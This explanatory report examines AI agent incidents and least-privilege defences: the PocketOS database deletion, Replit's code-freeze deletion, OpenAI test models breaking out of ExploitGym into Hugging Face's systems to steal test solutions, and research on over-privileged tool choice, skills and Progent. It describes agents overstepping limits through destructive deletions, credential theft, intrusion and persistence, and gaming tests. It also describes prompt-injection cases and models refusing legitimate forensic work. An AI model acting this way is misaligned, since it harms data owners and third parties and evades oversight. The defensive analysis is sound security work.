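The next day, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings. The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent the day helping customers rebuild the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers had no account in the restored database, although the payment company was still billing them.

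*AI coding assistant wipes company's entire database and then writes an apology* (Farrant, 2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long Railway had gone since the deletion without telling him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were already working again with the old backup, but their recent bookings were missing until Railway restored them on Sunday.

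Leib reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of Cooper and Crane making contact. Most of the delay therefore seems to have come before anyone able to restore the data took up the case, and it is unclear why that took two days. Crane says he alerted Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion, and quotes a reply in which Cooper said the deletion should not have been possible.

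The two companies also disagree about the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, so one request destroyed both, and he quotes a warning about this from Railway's documentation. Abdelwahab replies in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable. Both accounts could be accurate. A customer who sees no working backup and gets no answer from the provider has to act as though the data is gone.

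Railway says PocketOS got all its data back, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) also describes the recovery as apparently complete. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* says Railway recovered "a more recent backup". If so, a few bookings made just before the deletion could still be missing.

### Whether a narrower token was available

Crane complains that every Railway token gives full control and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab disputes this. Railway offered tokens for a whole account, one workspace, or one project, down to a single environment such as staging. Crane's token was the broadest kind. Railway also supported OAuth, which Railway (2026) had announced in January as a way to give outside applications limited access.

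Crane's claim is too strong, but Railway's reply only partly answers it. The account, workspace and project limits restrict where a token works, but Abdelwahab does not say they restrict what it can do there. If the web domains belonged to the production environment, even a token limited to that environment could probably have deleted the production volume. Crane needed a token that could only change domains. OAuth might have provided one, but Railway designed its OAuth support for outside applications, and Crane was using Railway's own command-line tool. Abdelwahab admits that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious.

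Railway changed the API within a week. According to Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), customers now have 48 hours to undo volume deletions made through the API, as they already did for deletions made on the dashboard. Crane noticed the loss within minutes, so this change alone would have made the disruption brief instead of lasting a weekend.

Crane also wants a confirmation step that an agent cannot complete by itself. He suggests typing the volume's name, or approving the deletion by text message or email. Typing the name would do little, since an agent can also put the name in a request. A text message to the owner's phone is a better check if the agent cannot read it or answer in the owner's place, as Costello could in the ServiceNow demonstration.

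An undo period for volumes also doesn't prevent other kinds of data loss. An agent with the database's password can empty the tables without deleting the volume. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reported in July that Claude Opus 5, a later model, had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data.

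Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens for the projects a user selects. This is safer than keeping a permanent token in a file. He also says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that is an overstatement. Deleting a volume was also a fixed function of the API, and an agent that finds a permanent token in a file can send its request directly to the API without using the MCP server.

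### Why an instruction is not a permission

PocketOS had given the agent written safety rules, and Cursor's system prompt contained others. When Crane asked for an explanation after the deletion, the agent listed rules it said it had broken. One prohibited guessing, and another prohibited destructive git commands unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, the second rule would not cover a request to delete cloud storage, because git is a program that tracks versions of code. The agent applied the rule to the deletion only in its later explanation.

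Crane presents this text as a confession. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* is more cautious, because a model generates such an answer from its training and the conversation so far, and agents can produce whatever seems likely to appease the user. Crane's question already implied that the agent had done wrong. The answer is decent evidence that the rules were in the model's input, but weak evidence of why it deleted the volume. A record of what the model wrote before the deletion would be more useful.

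Clearer rules might not have helped. In July 2025 an agent made by Replit, which offers an online service for building software with AI, deleted a customer's live database during a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. According to Nolan (2025), in *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, the agent then apologised for a "catastrophic failure on my part". The freeze prohibited all changes, so the agent had much less to interpret than under PocketOS's general rules, which left the model to decide whether they applied.

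An instruction is text in the model's input. It changes how likely each output is, but the model can still produce any tool call. A permission is a rule that other software applies when the call arrives. Railway's API received a request and a token that allowed it, but never received PocketOS's safety rules. If Replit's customer had been able to switch the agent to a read-only database login for the freeze, the database would have rejected any deletion the agent attempted.

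The difference matters more as companies use agents more. Suppose an agent deletes something against its instructions in one task out of 10,000, and that each task is independent of the others. If p is the chance of this in a single task, the chance of at least one such deletion in n tasks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the chance of a deletion on each task (p) is 0.0001, the chance of at least one deletion in 10,000 tasks (n) is 63%. A company whose 50 developers each give an agent 20 tasks a day will reach 10,000 tasks in ten working days. The error rate is invented, and the real one may be much lower, but any rate above zero makes a deletion almost certain over enough tasks. A token that cannot delete volumes prevents this kind of deletion unless the permission check has a bug.

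Cursor's Plan Mode is meant to restrict an agent to reading until the user approves its plan. Crane says that in December 2025 a member of Cursor's team acknowledged a critical bug in how the product enforced this mode, after an agent had deleted files despite being told to run nothing. Cursor's documentation also describes guardrails that can stop destructive tool calls, but Crane does not say which of them PocketOS had switched on. Tom's Hardware had seen no response from Cursor or Anthropic when it reported the recovery.

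Permissions cannot replace instructions entirely. A token can allow or prohibit the deletion of staging volumes, but it cannot limit deletion to the volumes the developer would want gone. A company has to rely on the model's judgement or ask a person to make that distinction.

### How often models choose more access than they need

PocketOS and Replit are single cases, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often models use more access than a task requires. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, using 544 simulated scenarios in fields such as databases, healthcare and cloud infrastructure. Each scenario gave the model a task and six tools: three ordinary tools with narrow access, and three with broader powers, such as administrator rights or the ability to skip an approval step. For a question about a calendar, for instance, one tool might read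 only the calendar and another the whole workspace, including email and files.

Every tool could complete the task alone, so a model did not need the powerful ones. Two AI models checked this for each scenario, and human reviewers then discarded the doubtful scenarios. The researchers also removed descriptions that made the narrow tools sound weak.

Their definition of an over-privileged choice compares the tools that remain. If p(t) is the privilege level of tool t, choosing tool h is over-privileged when there is some tool l that can do the task, that the model has not yet ruled out, and for which

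p(l) < p(h)

The model had up to five turns. When the model called a narrow tool, the simulation could return a temporary error unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The model could then retry the same tool, try another narrow one, or move to a more powerful one. The researchers counted a scenario against the model if it used a powerful tool before trying all the narrow ones it had.

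Eleven models took the test. Combining the paper's results for the different types of risk gives these overall rates:

| Model | Scenarios with an over-privileged choice |
|---|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 65% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 56% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 37% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 32% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 22% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 10% |
| GLM-5 | 9% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 3% |

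Temporary errors made GPT-5.2 much more likely to choose a powerful tool. It chose one straight away in only five scenarios, but did so in 13 more after one narrow tool failed and in another 35 after two failed. More than 90% of its over-privileged choices therefore followed a failure. The PocketOS agent also moved to a more powerful credential after a mismatch blocked it, although that mismatch may not have been temporary.

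The definition is strict enough to count a model as over-privileged if it tries two narrow tools, sees both fail and then uses an administrator's tool while a third narrow tool remains. Many human engineers would do the same, with some justification if the work is urgent. The scenarios also offered the powerful tools openly, whereas the PocketOS agent used a token that nobody had offered it. The test measures how readily models use broad access they already have, not how often they search for more.

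Claude 4.6 Sonnet did best by a wide margin. It belongs to the same generation as Claude Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. The researchers did not test Opus, so its rate might differ, but a model with a low rate in tests can still cause a disaster in use. Sonnet's worst field was infrastructure, at 7.1%, and PocketOS's agent was doing infrastructure work. The researchers suggest that models treat powerful operations as a normal response to infrastructure failures.

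### What reduced the over-privileged choices

Yang and colleagues first tried ordinary safety training, which teaches agents to refuse harmful requests. On a separate test of harmful behaviour, it cut one model's score from 67.4% to 10.5% and another's from 41.9% to 6.7%. But the first model's rate of over-privileged choices fell only from 68.8% to 62.5%, and the second's rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. This is not very surprising, since reading a calendar with an overpowered tool doesn't look like a harmful request.

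They also added a security principle to the system prompt, telling the model to prefer tools with the least privilege, avoid elevated permissions unless necessary, and retry at the same privilege level before moving up. This reduced over-privileged choices, but it worked less well once the narrow tools began to fail, when it was most needed.

Training aimed directly at the problem worked better. The researchers showed models examples of careful tool choice, then let them practise with a reward that favoured narrow tools and penalised powerful ones most when the model had not tried anything else first. Qwen3-8B's rate fell from about 65% to 27%, and two smaller models ended at 40% and 19%. Scores on general tests changed little. The largest drop was about 4%, in one small model's ability to choose tools.

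The training scenarios were new but followed the same design as the test, so the models may partly have learned the format. Real systems have many more tools and do not divide them into three safe and three risky ones. Even if the full gain carried over to real systems, a model that makes an unnecessary choice in 27% of such situations would still need outside limits on what it can delete. Other researchers have tried to build such limits.

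### Skills that bring their own access

Railway also recommends that customers install its agent skills. A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with program code, that an agent loads when it is relevant to a task. Railway's skills describe how its platform works and what to check before a change, which might have helped the PocketOS agent. But a skill's instructions are no more binding than a safety rule, and any code in the skill runs with the agent's permissions.

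Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skills in the Wild*, examined how risky such packages are. In December 2025 they collected 42,447 skills from two public marketplaces that do not require a security review. They kept 31,132 after removing duplicates, very short skills and others they could not use. Their scanner, SkillScan, searches the code for known dangerous patterns and uses language-model classifiers to assess the instructions.

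The scanner flagged 26.1% of the skills for at least one problem. Privilege escalation, which means gaining more access than the skill's stated purpose requires, appeared in 11.8%. That category includes both requests for excessive permissions and commands that run with administrator rights, so at most 11.8% of skills were flagged for excessive permissions. Data exfiltration, which means sending sensitive data such as passwords or source code to outsiders, appeared in 13.3%. The researchers rate credential harvesting as high severity, and only 5.2% of skills had any high-severity problem, so the scanner flagged at most 5.2% for credential harvesting.

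To estimate the scanner's errors, the researchers compared its results with 200 skills that they had labelled by hand. Its precision was 86.7%, meaning that about 13 in 100 flagged skills did not have a problem. Its recall was 82.5%, so it missed about 17 in 100 of those that did. The true share follows from

share flagged × precision ÷ recall = 26.1% × 0.867 ÷ 0.825 ≈ 27.4%

About 1,100 of the 8,126 flagged skills would be false alarms, and the scanner would have missed about 1,500 others. These errors nearly cancel, so the headline figure is a reasonable estimate by the researchers' definition, though it could be off by several percentage points because the comparison set was small. The errors could be larger for excessive permissions or credentials alone.

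The definition of a vulnerability affects the result more than the scanner does. Liu and colleagues count malicious code, careless code and merely dangerous patterns as vulnerabilities, because their method cannot reliably separate them. In a smaller sample, they flagged 67.4% of skills for testing a company's defences, though such tools may need to do things that look like an attack. They also left out 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, some of which marketplaces may have removed for being malicious. They count each skill once, regardless of how many users it has.

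A skill can surprise a user in the same way the token surprised Crane. The researchers describe a gap between what people approve and what a skill then does. They cite a demonstration in which security researchers disguised ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, as a skill for making animated images. Once the user had approved the skill, it could read and write files and download code without further approval.

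### Bad behaviour or broad access

Many accounts of the PocketOS deletion describe it as the work of a rogue agent. The model's behaviour does explain why the agent went looking for a credential when it could have asked Crane what to do, and why it then requested a deletion. Crane's token could delete volumes from the day he created it, but this did no harm while he used it only for domains.

Broad access explains why the request succeeded and why a staging task ended in the loss of production data. Limiting that access therefore seems a more dependable fix than using a more careful model, which would still send such requests, though less often. A token that worked only for domains would have made this request fail however careless the model was. Railway had built its 48-hour undo for people who delete things by mistake, so the danger did not begin with AI agents, although they may run into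 it more often.

Even with a token limited to domains, the agent could have removed the rental firms' web addresses and taken their sites offline. Some agents also need broad powers to do their jobs. A coding agent, for example, has to be able to change and delete files. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported in September that a Claude Code agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. An owner can restrict such an agent to one folder and keep a copy elsewhere, but what it does inside that folder depends on the model.

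Crane holds Railway more responsible than Cursor, while many users on X thought PocketOS was at least as much at fault, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PC Gamer quotes Crane's reply to someone who said he was blaming everything except PocketOS. He conceded that keeping a production key on the company's computer was a mistake, but compared the missing safeguards to airbags that a driver has paid for but that do not exist.

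PocketOS could have limited the loss by keeping a recent backup with another provider, even if every other safeguard had failed. But Railway, like Anyscale with Ray, was in a better position to protect all its users. Its website already gave people two days to undo the deletion of a volume, but Railway added the same protection to the API only after an agent had used the API to delete PocketOS's database.

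## Hugging Face, July 2026: AI agents as the intruder

PocketOS's agent deleted a database with a credential it found in its owner's files. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing did something similar on a much larger scale, using credentials they found inside the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website lets developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent has to find and exploit software flaws. The models left their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat on the tests by stealing the solutions.

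Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, when it knew only that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI made the connection on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke credentials found in OpenAI's own investigation and learned that they had already been revoked. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day.

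Hugging Face published a fuller account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. Its summary, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. OpenAI published its own technical report in August. According to Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, the models ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model that carried out most of the actions. Hugging Face describes their combined activity as that of a single agent.

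Some of the 17,600 actions took place outside Hugging Face. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* counts 3,779 actions on the first day, when the agent was mainly preparing the attack. Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) reports that the agent worked from the cloud platform Modal, where a customer had left an endpoint open to the public.

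### From one worker to the internal network

Hugging Face's servers use a program called a worker to automatically process datasets that users upload. The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two flaws in how the worker loaded data. One flaw let the dataset's settings point to files on the worker's own machine, which exposed its secrets and tokens. noze explains that the worker checked web addresses against an allow-list but did not check local paths. The other flaw let the settings contain code, which the worker then ran. As with Lilli's search endpoint, the software treated outside text as a command. Hugging Face says it has closed the routes that let a dataset run code.

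The agent then took control of the machine the worker ran on and collected more credentials. Some came from the cloud provider's metadata service, which gives rented machines their login details. Tailscale, whose product links a company's machines in a private network, says the agent also read a store of 136 production keys. Hugging Face revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. According to noze, Hugging Face also stopped programs in the cluster from contacting the metadata service. This is a more lasting fix than replacing credentials, because a later intruder could have taken the new ones from the same service.

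Tailscale recommends a proxy that adds the credential to each request, like the separate program that could have protected METR's key. Tailscale sells such a proxy and says it would have prevented the agent from reading the 136 keys and would have recorded every attempt to use one.

Some of the stolen credentials gave far more access than their owners needed. The worst belonged to a connector program shared by several internal clusters. A setup error had put its account in a group with administrator rights, so this one credential gave the agent control of all those clusters. Another key, intended for automated software tests, let its holder repeatedly add machines to the private network. Tailscale says the agent added 181 machines, but noze gives 181 as the number of devices the agent could reach.

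Hugging Face rebuilt the compromised machines and introduced stricter admission controls, which are rules that limit what a cluster can run. These could block some of the programs the agent started, but they would not stop an intruder from reading data with a genuine administrator credential. Preventing this requires giving the connector fewer rights.

The agent also found a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign access tokens, which let it make its own valid tokens. Short expiry times offer little protection against an intruder who can issue a new token whenever the old one runs out. The signing key therefore needs to be stored where ordinary workers can't read it.

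OpenAI had similar weaknesses in its own systems. Sabin reports that on 19 July OpenAI's agents read 956 stored secrets inside the company. In a separate test that day, another internal model used signing-key material that agents had left there earlier to create an administrator credential for itself.

### A weekend of missed warnings

According to noze's daily counts, about two-thirds of the agent's actions took place at the weekend (7,677 on Saturday and 3,892 on Sunday). Hugging Face's security software produced warnings during the attack. noze says the software failed to combine them into a single picture, while TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* says it did combine them but failed to alert the staff on call. The agent's last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut its network access. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that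 a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

According to Sabin, an OpenAI monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, almost two weeks before the agents' attack on Hugging Face, but the staff on call decided the evaluation could continue.

The number of actions also made the investigation difficult. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need more than seven working weeks. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct the attack and says this took hours instead of days. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work because the logs contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model. It ran the model on its own machines, so it did not have to send logs containing live credentials to another company.

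The agent had encoded its traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets that Hugging Face recovered after decoding it. If the company had replaced only the credentials found in the simple search, many stolen ones could have kept working. Hugging Face also replaced other secrets as a precaution, which protected against thefts that didn't appear in the logs.

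### What the agent read and what it changed

Hugging Face's findings, together with OpenAI's and Tailscale's, describe much more reading than alteration:

| Part of Hugging Face | What the agent read or copied | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' content | Five datasets, apparently related to the test's solutions | No changes found |
| Internal database for the dataset service | Records that included search-query logs | No changes |
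| Private source code | Four repositories | A pull request, but no unauthorised changes to the code |
| Published packages and container images | No access reported | No changes, according to digital fingerprints |
| Servers and private network | Production credentials and some internal data | Its own programs on the servers, and extra machines on the network |

The difference matters most for the source code. noze says the agent had permission to change it and opened a pull request to see how the automated release process responded. If the agent had altered a published package, the damage could have spread to everyone who installed the package, as happened with LiteLLM. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that finding no unauthorised package does not mean the agent had no write access. Similarly, network logs showed no bulk extraction from the internal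 database, but that doesn't rule out a smaller leak.

The agent's behaviour also limited the damage. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, told Forlini that the agent made every destructive request to the cloud provider as a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. PocketOS's agent did not do this. The agent that entered Hugging Face also seems to have been looking only for the test solutions. An intruder trying to take or damage customers' private models could have done much more with the same credentials, so the small number of datasets the agent read is weak evidence that Hugging Face's access controls worked.

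### What an AI intruder changes for access control

Hugging Face says the attack made ordinary weaknesses a bigger problem for defenders, because an AI agent can test more paths and replace failed ones faster. Forlini reports that most of the 17,600 actions failed. On Saturday the agent averaged one action every 11 seconds, including failed ones.

This reduces the protection a company gets from flaws being tedious to find. If one attempt in 1,000 reveals a new way to get further, a person making 100 attempts a day would need ten days on average to find one, while an agent working at Saturday's rate would need just over three hours. The comparison is rough, since many actions were not new attempts and a failed attempt can improve the next one. But according to noze, the connector's rights had been excessive for years, and the agent was using them within three days of its first recorded action.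 Delinea's *Every credential was a read* similarly argues that combinations of weaknesses have become much easier to find.

Speed also makes short-lived credentials less protective. At Saturday's average rate, an agent could take about 320 actions before a one-hour token expired. Expiry still stops a thief from using the token after that hour, but the token's scope has to limit what the thief can do before then.

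According to noze, the agent also persisted on eleven machines through programs that started again after being stopped. Removing one program would have achieved little while the agent still held working credentials, so defenders had to revoke its access and rebuild the machines at the same time. People can write programs that restart themselves, but an agent can also choose another route at any hour without a person's help.

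An AI intruder can make thousands of attempts, but it still needs a credential or a flaw to get past a working access check. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* therefore recommends the familiar measures of least privilege, short-lived credentials, and monitoring for programs' accounts that behave strangely. Monitoring could have helped here, because a key for software tests that suddenly adds dozens of machines to a network is suspicious even though the key is genuine.

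An agent's many failures can also help defenders, if someone notices them. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, says the agent's early probes each looked too minor to escalate. It recommends fake credentials and servers, because agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. A single attempt to use a fake key would justify waking the staff on call.

It is less clear how urgently most companies need to prepare for such an intruder. MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) argues that "machine speed" describes only a very small share of cyberattacks, since most criminals find ready-made services cheaper and more effective than building their own tools with AI. Fortune (2026) likewise described the Hugging Face attack as one of a small number of documented autonomous attacks, although Sysdig had reported another that month, a ransomware attack carried out by an agent.

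OpenAI's models were also unusual attackers because, according to TechTrenches, the company had switched off its normal safety classifiers and reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Most criminals would have to use a weaker model or get around a provider's safeguards. But some already use agents to search for exposed AI gateways, and the measures that would have contained OpenAI's models also work against slower intruders.

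### Familiar weaknesses and unknown flaws

Hugging Face judged that its weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could also have found them. noze goes further, arguing that the attack succeeded through identities rather than code, and that the connector's setup error mattered more than any unknown flaw. OpenAI's first account seems to contradict this. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that OpenAI attributed the break-in to stolen credentials and a zero-day, a flaw still unknown to the software's developers. OpenAI's models had already exploited another zero-day before reaching Hugging Face.

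The Record called the companies' accounts materially different, because Hugging Face described a malicious dataset instead. The two accounts can probably be reconciled. The dataset gave the agent both credentials and a way to run code, and a flaw can be new to its developers even if it belongs to a type programmers have known about for years. Hugging Face could not have installed a patch for a flaw nobody had reported, but it could have reviewed the worker for places where a stranger's dataset might supply a file path or a command.

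Familiar weaknesses therefore explain the agent's spread better than its entry. The agent needed the flaws in the data loader to get in, and no change to the connector's rights would have prevented that. But without readable keys and a connector with excessive rights, it would have struggled much more to get beyond the worker. It might have found another unknown flaw, but finding each one takes time and gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

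Willison (2026) concludes that the best models, without extra safeguards, will find an exploit if one exists. One successful attack can't establish that, because the models may have missed other flaws. But if Willison is even partly right, a company should assume that an intruder will sometimes take over a program that handles strangers' files, and give that program as little access as possible.

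Other AI developers have disclosed similar incidents, and some required less skill. In July Anthropic reported that three Claude models had entered three organisations' production systems during misconfigured security tests. According to Delinea, their methods were as basic as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident by September. Meta admitted that a model had hacked a real system during testing, Sabin reports. In September the Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. The Anthropic cases are better evidence than the Hugging Face attack that ordinary weaknesses can be enough for a model to break in.

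The legal consequences are unsettled. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to the police before it knew the source. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. Schneier asked why prosecutors were not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. In August, Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena, and attorneys general in other states asked it to preserve internal documents.

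## Least privilege for agents: designs and test results

Applying least privilege to Hugging Face's connector would have been fairly easy. The code of such a program is fixed, so an administrator can work out which requests it makes and remove every permission they don't require. But an agent chooses its tool calls as it runs, based on a request in ordinary language and whatever it reads, so nobody can list the calls beforehand.

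Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. At the start, the agent needs to find that email, but nobody can tell what else it will need. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent emails to be posted to the chat service Slack. The agent now needs to read other emails and post to Slack, and a different email would have required different permissions.

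The easy solution is to give the agent every permission that any task might require. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes this as typical, with agents able to call all their tools whether or not the current task needs them. Companies often did the same with software whose needs they could have predicted. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites a study which found that 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more access than they needed.

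### One issue, two tokens

Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub's MCP server. With an older type of token that covers the whole account, the assistant can use about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, in every repository the user can access. It needs two read-only tools to summarise the issues in one repository.

Suppose the user has 30 repositories and asks for a summary of a single issue. The account-wide token allows up to 1,200 combinations of tool and repository (40 × 30), of which 480 can make changes. Now suppose the issue contains a hidden instruction and the model does whatever it says:

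| What the fooled model could do | Account-wide token, 30 repositories | Read-only token, one repository |
|---|---|---|
| Give the user a false summary | Yes | Yes |
| Read private code in the other 29 repositories | Yes | No |
| Publish private code in a public repository | Yes | No |
| Change code in any of the 30 repositories | Yes | No |
| Leak this repository's contents through another tool, such as a web browser | Yes | Yes |

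The narrow token prevents most of the damage even though the model is just as easy to fool. However, users have to change tokens for each new task, which is inconvenient and will probably lead many of them back to the broad one.

A token also sets only coarse limits. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five places to apply least privilege: which tools the agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, which inputs the tool accepts, how much data it returns, and how much authority the agent passes to any sub-agent. The read-only token would limit the tools and the repository, but the agent would still receive the whole issue, including the hidden instruction.

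### Permissions declared in advance

Phones use declared permissions. An app lists the resources it uses, such as the camera or the user's contacts, and the operating system blocks access to any that the user has not allowed. This suits apps because their code largely determines what they will do. But a list for a general-purpose agent has to cover every task that someone might give it.

Agent skills have the same problem. Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that a skill usually describes how to reach a goal, while the model decides which tools to call. The same skill can therefore lead to different calls from one run to the next, which makes it hard for its author to declare them all.

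*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured how much a fixed list helps. It used 600 tasks from six departments of an invented company, and each task was labelled with which of 15 permissions it needs. Each permission in the riskiest group counts for three points, each in the middle group for two points and each in the safest group for one point, so an agent with all 15 has an exposure of 31 points.

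Giving each department its own fixed list of permissions removed 27.9% of this exposure. Some of the remaining access was needed for the current task, but much of it was there only for the department's other tasks. A fixed list is easy to check, and text that the agent reads later cannot change it. However, it does not stop attacks that use a permission on the list. An agent in the finance department could still read every record that someone in finance might need.

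One improvement is to attach conditions to the list. *SkillScope* (2026) rewrites a skill so that a sensitive action runs only when the user's current task calls for it. Deciding whether an action fits a task requires some understanding of both, so SkillScope uses language models for part of the analysis and checks their conclusions by running the skill.

### Permissions chosen for each task

Noyan's second layer predicts the permissions from the task's description. Noyan trained RoBERTa-large, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks and tested it on the other 100. Together with the departments' lists, this layer removed 84.4% of the exposure.

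That figure overstates the system's performance because it also counts permissions that the system was wrong to remove, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Because the test included no attacks, the figure measures only what an attacker could reach.

The RoBERTa system denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of the test tasks and granted at least one unnecessary permission in 23%. Claude Haiku 4.5, a larger model that Noyan gave six examples instead of training, denied a necessary one in 11% but granted an unnecessary one in 42%.

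Before the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real use that required fewer than 10% of tasks to be missing a permission and an average precision (the share of granted permissions that are necessary) of at least 90%. None of the 12 settings that Noyan reports for the two models met this standard. The objection that narrow permissions break useful tasks is therefore serious, at least when a model has to choose all the permissions before work begins.

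Noyan also tested rules, based on the company's written policy, that forbid dangerous combinations of permissions. The rules added no measurable benefit to the trained model. In a test without the model, they removed 11.5% to 13.6% of the exposure in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks.

RoBERTa-large costs little to run because it is small enough for a company to run on its own machines. Noyan cites published benchmarks in which models like RoBERTa take tens to hundreds of milliseconds and Haiku takes 0.6 to 1 second to begin its answer, but did not time the two models side by side.

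The model chooses the permissions before the agent starts, so a hidden instruction in a document the agent opens later cannot add permissions. But an attacker who can influence the task description can get the agent extra permissions. For example, if a support system turns each customer email into a task, the customer writes part of the description.

### Checking every tool call against a policy

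Shi and colleagues' system, Progent, also starts with permissions for the task, but it can change them as the agent learns more. A language model writes a policy, which is a list of rules that each name a tool and the inputs it may receive. A separate piece of ordinary software sits between the agent and its tools and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the example of Alice's email, the first policy allows only a search for that email. Once the agent has read it, the policy model proposes three more permissions: reading recent emails, looking up the user's Slack account and posting to Slack. This widens the policy, so Progent requires approval. When the agent finds the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that account. Progent applies this change automatically because it only narrows the policy.

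One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. The agent follows it and tries to send the email. Because no rule allows this, Progent blocks the call and returns an error message. The agent then posts the summary.

Progent needs a reliable way to tell a wider policy from a narrower one. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

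A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. Any other change is an expansion, including one that swaps one permission for another. To make the comparison, Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that works out whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would not. If there is none, the agent's permissions can only have shrunk or stayed the same.

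This guarantees that a hidden instruction can't widen the policy without approval, even if it fools both the agent and the model that writes the policy. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had criticised Progent because malicious text in a tool's result might lead Progent to relax its rules. That criticism still applies when the user approves every change.

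Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel, Slack and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that the agent reads. Both the agent and the policy writer were GPT-4o, now an old model. The share of successful attacks depended on how Progent handled changes to the policy:

| Setting | Successful attacks |
|---|---:|
| No defence | 39.9% |
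| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved | 1.0% |
| Updates, with every expansion refused | below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

On a second set of tests, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9% with every expansion approved. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones, and handwritten rules stopped them all. On both sets, the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without Progent.

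The 1.0% result is good, but it can't be due to the solver's guarantee, because Progent granted every expansion in that setting. The policy model must have written narrow policies and usually ignored the planted instructions. Attackers might do better by aiming their text at the policy model. Shi and colleagues tried an attack adapted to exploit users' mistakes, and report that Progent still reduced its success substantially.

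Progent's benefit is smaller in absolute terms for newer models. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 6.8% of the attacks succeeded without any defence and 0.5% succeeded with Progent. That is still a reduction of more than 90%, which matters to a company whose agents read thousands of outside documents.

Shi and colleagues also compared Progent with a simpler defence, in which a model chooses the tools before the task begins but sets no limits on their inputs. The simpler defence allowed more attacks and completed fewer tasks. If the task involves emailing Alice, it must either remove the email tool, which prevents the task, or allow emails to anyone. Limits on inputs avoid this choice by allowing emails only to Alice. The safer reset function for Instagram similarly protected accounts by not accepting an address as input.

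Extra model calls are the main running overhead. Progent uses one to write the first policy, one after each tool call to decide whether the policy might need changing, and another if so. A task with five tool calls can need up to 11 extra calls.

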